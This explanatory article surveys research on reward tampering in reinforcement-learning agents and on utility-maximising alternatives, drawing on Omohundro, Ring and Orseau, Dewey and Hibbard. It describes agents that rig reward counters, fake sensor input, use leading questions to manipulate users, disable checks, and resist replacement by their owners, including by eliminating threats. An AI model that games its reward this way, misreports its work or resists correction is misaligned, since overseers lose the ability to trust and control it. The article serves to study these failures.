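# Reward tampering and the case for agents that maximise a utility function instead of a reward signal

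## Two kinds of objective: received reward and utility over outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical signal called the reward. The designer sets up the reward to increase when the agent does its task. In reward tampering, the agent increases its reward by interfering with the process that produces the signal, and may leave the task undone. Older texts often call this wireheading, a looser term that comes from experiments on brain stimulation.

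Since the 2000s, researchers have argued that the cause of reward tampering is the agent's objective, and that better security around the reward will not remove it. An agent that aims to receive reward gains by taking control of whatever delivers it. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, describes a different kind of agent, which predicts the outcomes of its actions and ranks them by a utility function it already has. Proponents argue that such an agent gains little or nothing from tampering. However, someone has to specify the utility function, and the agent may resist later corrections to it. Some researchers also doubt that trained systems pursue reward at all.

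### What a reinforcement-learning agent maximises

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto give the standard definitions in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. At each discrete time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. Often the agent cannot see the whole state and has only an observation, such as a camera image. Its policy may then need to use the whole history of observations and actions.

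The return is the sum of the rewards from now until the final step. If a task has no natural end, each reward is multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay, so later rewards count for less. Outcomes are uncertain, so the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. If a search on a low battery has an illustrative 0.8 probability of bringing in two cans and a 0.2 probability of ending in a rescue, its expected reward is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1.

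Sutton and Barto stress that the designer must choose rewards so that an agent that maximises them also achieves the designer's goal. They also place the computation of reward outside the agent, because it defines the agent's task and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". This is an assumption of the formal model. A real robot's reward comes from a program on a computer, and the assumption does not prevent the robot from gaining access to that computer.

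### Utility, and reward as a special case of it

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes. The basic rule of expected utility theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to "choose the act with the highest expected utility". The survey chapter *Decision Theory* gives expected utility as the sum of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. The averaging is the same as for reward, but utility is a number the agent uses in its own planning, not a signal that reaches it. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI safety, remarks in *Utility versus Reward function* that an agent can make good states of the world more probable but does not "receive" any utility.

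Formally, a reward maximiser is also a utility maximiser. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent by its history, the sequence of its actions and percepts, where a percept is everything that reaches the agent from the environment in one step. The agent's belief gives the probability of the next percept, given the history and the next action. A utility function u assigns each history a number between 0 and 1, and total utility is the discounted sum u(h₁) + γu(h₂) + γ²u(h₃) + …, where hₜ is the history up to step t. Reinforcement learning is the special case in which each percept consists of an observation and a reward, eₜ = (oₜ, rₜ), and u(hₜ) = rₜ. The utility of a history is then the last reward in it, and the rest of the history matters only as evidence about future rewards.

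Maximising expected utility does not by itself make an agent safe from tampering, because the RL agent (the agent that chooses actions to maximise the total reward it will receive) does that too. Utility functions can also express little that reward functions cannot. Armstrong proves that when the agent knows how many steps it has, any utility function over possible worlds has a matching reward function over histories that leads to the same choice of policies. With an endless future, the match is only partial. His counterexample is an agent with two actions, A and B, and a utility of 1 if it never chooses B and 0 if it ever does. Armstrong builds the matching rewards from the utility expected after each history if the agent followed a fixed default policy from then on. If the default is to choose B, that expected utility is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to keep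 choosing A.

The two kinds of objective still differ despite the equivalence, because the rewards in Armstrong's theorems are values of a fixed mathematical function, which no agent can overwrite, and the theorems hold only for agents that calculate all probabilities perfectly. A robot's reward is the output of a device, which the robot may be able to alter. For tampering, it matters whether the agent's utility depends on the reward it receives or on the state of the world it predicts. If the utility function can change, it also matters which version the agent uses to judge the future.

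### The robot and its counter

Suppose a delivery robot has ten time steps. Its reward comes from a counter, a program on the depot's computer that gives a reward of 1 for each parcel delivered. If the robot works normally, it can deliver six parcels, for a reward of 6. It can instead spend the first step altering the counter to give a reward of 1 on each of the nine remaining steps, whatever happens. It then receives a reward of 9 and delivers no parcels.

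The RL agent compares a reward of 6 with a reward of 9 and rigs the counter. An agent whose utility is the number of parcels that arrive instead uses its model of the world to predict that number under each plan. It compares 6 with 0 and delivers the parcels. This agent may know just as much about the counter, and can foresee the nine readings of 1, but it doesn't include them when it calculates utility.

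The RL agent does not need to be sure of success to try tampering with the counter. Suppose normal work brings 0.6 parcels per step and a failed attempt uses up only one step. If the attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected reward is 9p + 5.4(1 − p), which exceeds the 6 expected from normal work once p is greater than one in six. A clumsy robot with a one-in-ten chance will therefore deliver parcels, but the owner can infer very little from this about how a more skilled robot with the same objective would behave. For the agent that counts predicted parcels, the attempt is worth 5.4(1 − p), which is below 6 for any p.

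*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a more general version of the comparison. The agent there can rewire its reward so that every later reward equals a fixed value. Under one of the proof's assumptions, the resulting total is higher than the agent could get by any course of action without tampering. Some such assumption is necessary. If the robot received a reward of 1 for working on each of the ten steps, it would get 10 by working and 9 by tampering, so it would leave the counter alone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) similarly notes that an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state has nothing to gain from changing it.

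The robot's choices also depend on which version of its utility function evaluates future steps. Suppose the designer writes the parcel count into a file as the robot's utility function, and the robot can overwrite the file with "1 at every step". If the robot values each future step by the function that will be in force at that step, overwriting is worth 9 again. If it values all of them by the function in force today, overwriting is worth 0. Everitt and Hutter express the difference with a single subscript. Let Sₜ be the state at step t, Θₜ the version of the reward function in force at step t, and k the present step. The standard agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future steps, and the modified agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ). The modified agent still has a reward function, but uses it to evaluate predicted outcomes, as decision theory uses a utility function. *Modification-Considering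 Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) lists this approach, current-reward-function optimisation, among the field's long-standing ideas under the name "current utility optimization".

### Tampering, and exploiting a faulty reward function

After the robot has tampered with the counter, its observed reward (the number it actually receives) is 9. Its intended reward, the number it would receive if reward tracked what the designer wants, is 0. The two can also differ without any tampering. Suppose the counter adds 1 whenever a parcel passes the customer's door, and the robot carries one parcel in and out all day. The implemented reward function, the program that computes the observed reward, is then working as written, but its author wrote it to reward the wrong thing.

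In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues distinguish tampering from "reward gaming", their term for exploiting a badly specified reward function. In their example of gaming, researchers trained a reward model, which is a reward function learned from human feedback, on Atari games. They then froze it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The agent's reward from the model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Their example of tampering is *Super Mario World*, where a player can execute arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory program a higher score for itself. They thought the known examples of tampering were "somewhat contrived".

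The two failures call for different remedies. The designer can try to reduce gaming by making the reward function more accurate, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) show a limit to this in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this can hold only if one of the two reward functions is constant, and a constant reward function cannot guide an agent. Greater accuracy does not prevent tampering, because the agent bypasses or replaces the accurate function. Leike and colleagues suggest strengthening the software, the hardware and the feedback process. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, doubt that such defences will hold against ever more capable agents, and propose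 changing the agent's incentives instead. Their proposal does not prevent gaming, because an agent that judges the future by its present reward function will exploit a mistake in that function as readily as any other agent.

Tampering can occur in three places:

- The function. The agent changes the program that computes the reward, or the memory that holds the result. Fixing the counter is a case of this.
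- The inputs. The agent leaves the program alone and feeds it false information. Everitt and Hutter imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving.
- The feedback. Where people's judgements train the reward function, the agent can influence the people or the data, for instance by keeping a user from giving feedback at all. Since this changes what the function becomes, it is a form of tampering with the function.

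These categories can overlap. Everitt and Hutter class input tampering as both tampering and reward gaming, because the reward function is intact but gives the wrong reward for the inputs it receives. They also point out that a description of states, actions and rewards alone is not enough to determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function. Someone has to specify which part of the environment counts as the reward function and which ways of changing it are legitimate.

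The remedy depends on where the tampering happens. Suppose the robot evaluates its predictions with the counter's present program, but that program works on scanner readings, and the robot can spend one step taping a picture of a parcel over the scanner. The program gives 9 for taping up the picture and 6 for honest work, so the robot still cheats, even though it doesn't rewrite the counter. The picture would get 0 only if the robot's utility depended on the parcels themselves.

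### The argument in eight steps

1. The agent chooses the course of action with the highest expected total of whatever its designers built it to maximise.
2. For an RL agent, this is the reward it will receive, whatever process produces it.
3. The process that produces the reward is a part of the world that the agent can change, and the agent can predict the effects of a change.
4. Some such change brings more reward than any honest course of action.
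5. So the RL agent tampers (from 1 to 4).
6. A utility agent scores predicted outcomes by the function it holds now, and tampering does not alter those scores.
7. Its predictions describe the outcomes themselves and not only signals about them, and its function scores outcomes as the designer would.
8. So the utility agent has no reason to tamper for the sake of a higher score (from 1, 6 and 7).

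The claim that agents are able to tamper (premise 3) used to be the speculative part of the argument. In 2019, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter wrote that agents of the time could not do this kind of hacking in most environments. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) cites a series of later studies in which agents disabled checks, leaked the correct answers or falsified intermediate measurements inside their task environments. If an agent also rewrites the code that runs it, such changes can carry over from one version to the next and accumulate. These cases show that agents can tamper but don't establish their motive, since an agent may falsify a measurement without any plan to maximise reward.

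An RL agent has that motive (premise 2) by definition, but the systems that reinforcement learning produces may not. A commenter on the forum post *agi will have learnt utility functions* describes reward as a signal that updates a system's cognition and need not be among the system's goals.

Others dispute the claim that tampering does not change the scores (premise 6). In *Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), Heinisch proposed replacing the reward of a theoretical universal agent with a utility function. One reader replied that this changes only the name, because any machine must compute its measure of success somewhere and will therefore end up altering that computation. The objection holds against an agent that aims at the computation's future output, but not against one that uses the computation only to rank its plans now, since a later change to the output does not affect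 the current ranking. Such an agent may, however, have a reason to protect its function from the designers' own corrections.

Premise 7, which requires the agent to predict real outcomes and score them correctly, is the hardest to meet. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* assumes part of it in a note, which sets aside reward maximisers because they may wirehead and supposes a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs. Heinisch called specifying such a function "strictly harder" than specifying rewards, because the designer must know it ahead of time, but also strictly safer. Another reader asked how a machine can tell real from apparent utility when it has only sensory data. The parcel robot faces this problem because it has to infer facts about the parcels from its scanner and camera.

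## 2003–2011: The first arguments that a reward maximiser will seize its reward

A machine that can rewrite its own program can also rewrite its own objective, so its designer has to decide which rewrites the machine will accept. Between 2003 and 2011, a few theorists worked out what such machines would do under different objectives. They concluded that a capable planner tends to protect its objective. This helps the designer only if the objective refers to the task the designer wants done, and an objective of receiving reward doesn't refer to that task.

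### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a computer that runs two programs side by side. One program interacts with the world and can be any ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other searches for mathematical proofs about the machine itself, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software, the known facts about the environment and a utility function u. When the searcher has a candidate replacement for the machine's code, it looks for a proof of the statement

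u(switch to the new code now) > u(keep the present code).

The machine switches only after it finds such a proof. Keeping the present code includes continuing the search, so the right-hand side already includes the value of any better rewrite the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine accepts is the best one available to it, provided its axioms are consistent. But the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements will have no proof, no matter how much computing power the machine has.

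The same test applies to the objective u, so the machine may replace u only if the new function is provably better according to u. A machine whose u counted delivered parcels would therefore leave u unchanged, like the delivery robot that values every future step by its current function.

Schmidhuber's typical choice of u, however, is expected future reward:

u(s, Env) = E[ r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ].

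Here s is the machine's internal state, Env is the state of the environment, t is the present step, T is the last step of the machine's life, and r is a reward input stored inside s. A machine with this objective will preserve its aim of receiving reward, but this does not keep the reward tied to any task. In one sample axiom, Schmidhuber assumes that only external inputs can change the bits that carry the reward. Without that assumption, code that sets those bits to their highest value could pass the test. Schmidhuber describes a similar case in "uninteresting environments", where the best policy is to repeat one pleasurable action forever, and the machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

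The Gödel machine does not require a reward. In a later summary, *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), Schmidhuber describes u as an arbitrary function that the user defines, and gives expected reward only as an example. The design therefore separates keeping an objective stable, which the proof requirement handles, from choosing an objective worth keeping, which it leaves to the user.

### Omohundro's argument for goal preservation

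Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain tendencies, or "drives", unless their designers explicitly counteract them. One of these drives is to protect the utility function from modification, so on his account stable objectives do not depend on a special design. He presented the paper at a conference on artificial general intelligence in March 2008.

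A system that makes its algorithms more efficient benefits for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to modify itself. But if a modification changes its goals, it will spend just as long pursuing goals that are wrong by its current standards. In Omohundro's example, an arsonist changes the utility function of a book-loving agent so that the agent loves burning books. The future agent would destroy books instead of collecting them. An agent that can foresee this will go to great lengths to prevent it, for example by storing copies of its utility function in several places and checking them for errors.

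This assumes that the system has a utility function. Omohundro expects it to have one because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles until its fuel runs out. A system that inspects its own code has a reason to remove such inconsistencies. According to the expected utility theorem, a system without them behaves as if it maximised some utility function.

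Omohundro allows three exceptions to the rule that an agent will preserve its utility function. An agent may gain by changing the function if it refers to its own stored form, as in "the total time for which my stored utility function is zero". It may delete a part that it never expects to use, if storage is scarce enough. It may also add a desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm the agent itself, and show the change to an opponent, because a credible threat can deter an attack. In all three cases, the function's storage or visibility affects outcomes that the agent already values, so the agent is still judging the change by its present utility function.

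*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a transcript of the conference presentation, applies the argument to wireheading. Its chess robot has a memory register that counts wins, and faces the same choice as the delivery robot with its counter. The chess robot gains by incrementing the register only if its utility function refers to the register and not to games won in the world. The paper adds that the machine's model of the world includes the machine itself, so the machine predicts that it would win fewer games if it incremented the register, because it would spend time on the register that it could have spent on chess.

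Omohundro then explains why humans are vulnerable to drugs with a variation on the chess machine. Suppose that engineers evolve the machine instead of programming it, and that it cannot reach its own internals while it evolves. It might end up with the utility function "maximise the value of this counter", where the counter is connected to a sensor that registers wins. The machine would play good chess during evolution because winning is the only way to raise the counter, so its play would not reveal whether its objective was to win or to raise the counter. If the engineers later give it access to its internals, it will correctly conclude that it can do much better by raising the counter directly.

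Omohundro also gave a real example of a corrupted measure of success. Eurisko, a learning program from the 1970s, rated its own rules by how often they contributed to good results. One rule that arose in the program only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of rules that had proposed them, which earned it a very high rating. The case shows that a program's ratings can stop reflecting useful work when the rules being rated can edit the record of who deserves credit. It does not confirm the argument about foresight, because Eurisko did not plan to corrupt its ratings.

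The argument for goal preservation applies equally to changes that the designers want. In a later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), Omohundro notes that the chess robot would resist being made to play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. These arguments are informal and concern systems that plan ahead and understand themselves. A formal proof about self-modification, with explicit conditions, followed only in 2016.

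### The delusion box

Omohundro's chess machine is safe because its model represents chess games correctly. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) examined agents whose objectives depend on what they observe, and let those agents control their own observations.

Their agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter had defined. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to environments with shorter programs, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but it is useful in theory because its mistakes cannot come from a lack of computing power. Ring and Orseau keep this structure and let the utility function vary. Let h be the history of actions and observations up to the present, a an action and o an observation. The value of an action is

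v(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | h, a) · v(h, a, o),

which averages over the possible next observations, using the agent's probabilities ρ. The value of a history is

v(h) = w(t, |h|) · u(h) + maxₐ v(h, a).

The first term is the utility u of the history at this step, multiplied by a weight w that depends on how far in the future the step is. The second is the value of the best action from there on. The four agents that Ring and Orseau compare differ only in u and w.

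| Agent | Utility of a history | Weight on future steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The latest reward, between 0 and 1 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the observations so far meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Halves with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted its latest observation, otherwise 0 | Equal for a fixed number of steps |
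| Knowledge-seeking | Higher when the history has ruled out more of the possible environments | All on one distant step |

The delusion box sits between the inner environment and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation oᵉ, and the box applies a function d to it, so the agent receives o = d(oᵉ). Each action combines an ordinary action in the inner environment with a new program for d. At the start, d leaves every observation unchanged. The agent does not know in advance that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign the box a high enough probability for their argument to hold. Using the box is an extreme form of input tampering, because the agent can give itself any observation.

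### Which agents use the box

The RL agent's reward is part of its observation, so it can program the box to output a reward of 1, the maximum, at every step. The only remaining question is how confident it must be that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r its average reward without the box. If it tries to use the box, it receives 1 when the box exists and, at worst, 0 when it does not. The value of trying is therefore at least

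P · 1 = P.

If it does not try, it receives r when the box exists and, at best, 1 when it does not. The value of not trying is therefore at most

P · r + (1 − P) · 1 = 1 − P(1 − r).

The agent is certain to prefer the box once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r). Adding P(1 − r) to both sides gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

For an agent with an average reward of 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent that receives no reward from honest work switches at 0.5 at the latest, and one with an average of 0.9 switches at about 0.91 at the latest. If the average is 1, the threshold is also 1, because the box can't increase the agent's reward.

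Ring and Orseau write that the agent uses the box "no later than" this point, because each bound assumes the case least favourable to using it. More ordinary assumptions lower the threshold. If honest work yields 0.6 whether or not the box exists, and a failed attempt yields 0, the agent tries the box once P exceeds 0.6. If a failed attempt loses the agent no reward, any probability above zero is enough. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that a Gödel machine would not prevent this. Such a machine accepts whatever provably serves its objective, and the box serves the objective of receiving reward.

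The goal-seeking agent is a more surprising case, because it has a fixed utility function and no reward signal. Suppose three particular camera images in a row would meet its goal, and honest work takes ten steps to produce them. Utility halves with each step of delay, so honest work is worth 2⁻¹⁰. The box can start displaying the three images immediately, which is worth at least P · 2⁻³. The agent therefore uses the box when P exceeds 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1/128. In general, if the shortest sufficient sequence of observations has length n and honest work takes l steps, the threshold is 2ⁿ⁻ˡ, so the agent needs less confidence to use the box when the real task takes longer.

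This agent never changes its utility function and judges every future by its current one. It still leaves the task undone, because the function depends only on observations, and the right images count as success wherever they come from. A stable objective is therefore not enough to prevent tampering. Bill Hibbard responded in 2012 by defining utility over the agent's model of the environment instead of over its observations.

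The prediction-seeking agent uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. It makes many errors while identifying a complex environment exactly, but far fewer while learning that the environment contains a box. Once it believes the box exists, it can feed itself a constant signal and never make another error.

The knowledge-seeking agent has the opposite incentive. It gains when an observation rules out some of the environments it still considers possible. If all the remaining environments contain a delusion box, real observations can help it tell them apart, but output that it wrote itself cannot. Ring and Orseau conclude that it will not use the box consistently, and they suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, this agent seeks only knowledge. It has no reason to deliver a parcel unless the delivery would teach it something,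 so the result offers little to a designer who wants an agent for some other task.

The RL agent can still observe the world, because it needs to replace only the reward and can leave the rest of each observation unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, so they no longer receive information about the world. Ring and Orseau compare the agents' behaviour to human drug use, and find the comparison closer for the agents that lose this information.

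They call their results "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. The RL threshold follows from its assumptions by simple algebra. The conclusion about knowledge-seeking is less secure, because they argue it for an agent that already knows its environment and only expect a learning agent to behave similarly.

### From seizing reward to survival

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a delusion box, which has all the reward it can get, is harmless only while nothing can interrupt it. In the second half of their paper, they place the agent's program inside the environment, where other forces can read and overwrite it. They also define a survival agent, whose utility at each step is 1 if its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise.

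They then consider a simple case in which the RL agent's program can either stay as it is or turn into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0. While the program is intact, the best policy is to set the box to a reward of 1. The reward is therefore 1 when the program is intact and 0 when it is not, which matches the survival agent's utility function. The two agents also weigh the future in the same way, so their best policies are identical.

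Suppose the agent plans over 100 steps and its owner intends to replace its program after step 40. The agent expects a total reward of 40 if the replacement goes ahead and 100 if the agent prevents it. Preventing the replacement adds 60 to the total, while doing the owner's work adds nothing, since the reward is already at its maximum. The agent can also foresee the replacement, because it has falsified only its reward and still receives accurate information about everything else.

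The exact match depends on the special case, in which only two programs are possible and the simpleton always gets 0. Ring and Orseau say the argument applies more generally and that RL agents with a delusion box can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", but they do not derive those circumstances. The general mechanism is more plausible than the exact match, because an agent with permanent access to maximum reward can lose reward only by losing that access, so it has a reason to defend both the access and itself.

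The other agents fit the pattern less closely. A goal-seeking agent cannot watch for danger while using the box, so it may first look for a safe state. The paper lists hiding, eliminating threats and negotiating as ways to reach one. If the inner environment is safe enough, the agent may pursue its goal there without using the box. The prediction-seeking agent has a similar conflict, because it needs information to survive but makes prediction errors whenever it gathers any. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its program, but it gains nothing from surviving unless it observes something new.

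Aiming only at survival has a disadvantage for the agent too. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the survival agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action, and then restores it. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never takes the action again, so it will not find out if the environment later changes and the action becomes safe.

### Dewey's observation-utility maximisers

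At the same conference, Daniel Dewey presented this problem as a case against reinforcement learning for very capable machines. In *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011), he argued that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward. Humans do not share this goal, so he expected highly capable agents of this kind to often "work at cross-purposes to us".

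Dewey first replaces the reward with a utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and observations. The resulting agent, an observation-utility maximiser, chooses the action a that maximises

Σₕ P(h | past, a) · U(h).

The sum is over every complete history h that could follow. P is the probability of that history given the past and the chosen action, and U is a function the designer supplies. AIXI fits the same formula if U(h) is the sum of the rewards in h.

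In an early draft, Dewey points out that this form covers every possible agent. For any agent A, we can define U(h) as 1 if every action in h is the one A would have taken, and 0 otherwise. An observation-utility maximiser with this U behaves exactly like A. For instance, Omohundro's agent that circles between three cities would count as a perfect maximiser, because U can give 1 to histories of endless circling.

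Forum readers disagreed about what this construction achieves. One critic called it trivial, because the only way to compute such a U is to run A, see what it does and label that action with a 1. The label therefore doesn't affect the choice or help anyone predict it. A defender answered that the result still meets the definition of a utility maximiser. Both are correct, but they address different questions. An agent can fit the form of an observation-utility maximiser and still tamper. Ring and Orseau's RL agent and goal-seeking agent both fit it, and both use the delusion box. Any protection has to come from the particular U, which Dewey's first step leaves the designer to write.

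Others doubted that removing the reward signal changes anything in a real machine. In a Usenet discussion of the draft, Curt Welch objected that some hardware must calculate the value, and the agent can seize that hardware. A reader later put the same objection to Heinisch. Tyler (2011), in the thread *Learning What to Value*, replied that there is some difference, because the designer can build the goal into an agent that does the calculation itself, whereas an agent that receives reward from outside has to work out the goal from the signal. Tyler conceded that this might not matter much for wireheading, and expected such systems to be at risk without special care.

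The answer to Heinisch's reader applies here too, because Dewey's formula uses U only to rank histories before the agent acts. The objection is still a useful warning to engineers, since a system built to approximate the formula might learn to maximise the calculator's output.

### Value learners

Dewey's main proposal is for designers who cannot write down the right U. A value learner starts with many candidate utility functions, or "a pool of possible utility functions" in the passage that LessWrong's entry on value learning quotes. It also has a rule P(U | h), which gives the probability that U is the right function if the history turns out to be h. It chooses the action a that maximises

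Σₕ P(h | past, a) · Σᵤ P(U | h) · U(h).

The agent scores each possible future by averaging the candidate utility functions, weighted by how strongly the evidence in that future supports each one. A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, explains the rule with a drone that can deliver a customer's sandwich to their home or their workplace. Suppose the drone thinks each destination is equally likely to be right, a correct delivery is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking the customer lowers utility by 0.1. If it flies to the home without asking, its expected utility is 0.5. If it asks, hears "home" and flies there, the evidence in that future fully supports the utility function that favours home delivery, so the future is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. The value is the same if the customer says "workplace" and the drone flies there, so the expected utility of asking is 0.9.

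If the drone scored every future by its present beliefs about U, it would never ask. Flying home after hearing "home" would still count as only half right and be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, less than the 0.5 from flying home at once. A value learner therefore has to judge each future by what it would have learned in that future.

Although a value learner resembles the robot that values each future step by whatever function is in force at that step, and so overwrites its own file, the post argues that it avoids ordinary wireheading because its update over utility functions is "an abstract process, not a physical one". The designer fixes the rule P(U | h) in advance, and the rule determines which events count as evidence. If the drone edits its memory to read "all destinations are correct", that edit is another event in the history, and a sensible rule would give it no weight. The inner sum Σᵤ P(U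 | h) · U(h) depends only on h, so it is a single fixed utility function over histories. A value learner is thus an observation-utility maximiser whose designer has specified U indirectly.

The designer must still specify the rule for what counts as evidence. Dewey's abstract says that value learners can maximise any unknown utility function if we provide "an idea of what constitutes evidence about that utility function". A poor rule can reward the drone for manipulating its customer. Suppose the workplace is farther away, so a correct delivery there is worth only 0.6. Asking neutrally is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.7. The drone could instead ask a leading question that always gets the answer "home". If the rule treats that answer as reliable evidence, asking the leading question is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the drone asks it. If the rule treats the answer as uninformative, the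 two functions remain equally likely and the leading question is worth only 0.4.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when value-learning agents have this kind of incentive, and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent without it. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a later post introducing a 2020 paper, warns that even updating a prior on evidence can leave room for manipulation. One reason it gives is that facts about the world do not by themselves determine what people prefer, so someone has to specify how the agent should connect the two.

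## 2012–2016: Utility over a model of the world instead of over sensor readings

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent used the delusion box because its utility function scored camera images. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent should score its model of the environment instead. He took the idea from how he thinks about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged that they were reasonably happy. He based this judgement on a mental model, and a false report about the dogs would not have made them any happier.

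### From history to model to utility

Hibbard's agent computes utility in two steps. It first looks for the program that best explains its history h of actions and observations. This is the program q that maximises

P(h | q) · ρ(q).

P(h | q) is the probability that q would produce the observations in h, given the agent's actions. ρ(q) is a prior probability that halves with each extra unit of program length. Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. A program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. A program that makes both outputs equally likely gives it 0.125. With so little data, these values are nearly equal, so the prior makes the shorter program more probable.

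The winning program has internal variables, which stand for parts of the environment. In the second step, the agent computes utility from these variables. Since the program can involve chance, several histories z of its internal variables may fit what the agent has seen, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z).

The designer decides what u_q rewards. Suppose the delivery robot's model gives a probability of 0.9 that a parcel is in the customer's hall and 0.1 that it is still in the van. If u_q counts delivered parcels, the utility is 0.9. The scanner reading affects this number only as evidence about where the parcel is.

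The agent needs a model of the world before it can apply a utility function defined over that model. Hibbard therefore starts it with a training utility function that makes it learn about the environment, then switches to the model-based function. He expects real-world agents to keep learning after the switch.

### A worked example

In one of Hibbard's two examples, the environment contains a bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent has a sensor that shows the bit, and at each step it bets on the bit's next value. Its utility is 1 if the bet is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agent can also write any value into the sensor, which gives it a simple delusion box.

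During training, the agent can discover that the sensor and the bit are separate. If it overwrites the sensor for a step or two and then stops, the sensor returns to the value it showed before. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the bit. This new variable matches the utility function's description, "the environment variable that is observed".

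With an untampered sensor, the agent bets correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth. Its average utility is (3 × 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it writes its own sensor readings, it loses track of the bit and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

An agent that compared its bets with the sensor reading instead of the bit would use the box, because it could then write each bet into the sensor and score 1 at every step, which is more than 0.875.

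In Hibbard's other example, the agent's utility depends on a variable that no sensor displays. Three bits follow a rule that fails on one step in a hundred, and the agent sees two of them and guesses the third. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, puts the agent's success rate at 0.99 with unaltered sensors and 0.5 when it writes the readings itself.

In both examples, false readings do not change the variable the agent values, and they deprive the agent of information it needs. In a fully deterministic environment, however, an agent with an accurate model could predict everything without its sensors, so it would neither gain nor lose by corrupting them. Hibbard replies that our universe is not deterministic. He also acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion.

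### What a model-based utility function needs

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the method needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a poor model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. If it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer, it may shoot itself in the head while trying to dry its hair. This argument does not cover errors about the sensors themselves. If the delivery robot's model has no variable for the parcel apart from the scanner reading, the robot will again count the picture taped over the scanner as a delivery. Hibbard's agent avoids this error because it overwrites its sensor during training and observes what happens afterwards.

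The designer must also write the utility function so that it refers to valued things in a model the agent has not yet learned. Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, they can program the model and the utility function together. If they know nothing about the environment, they cannot write a model-based utility function at all. The physical world falls in between, so the designer supplies specifications that the agent matches to structures in its learned model. Hibbard's example is a function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The specification of John Smith might include his name, his address, a physical description and photographs.

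Hibbard assumes that algorithms for this matching exist but does not describe them. If a specification matches nothing, the agent fails or keeps exploring. A wrong match could do more harm, since the agent would pursue the wrong thing with no sign of an error. Everitt and Hutter later analysed the approach under the name "belief-based rewards", which work only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs.

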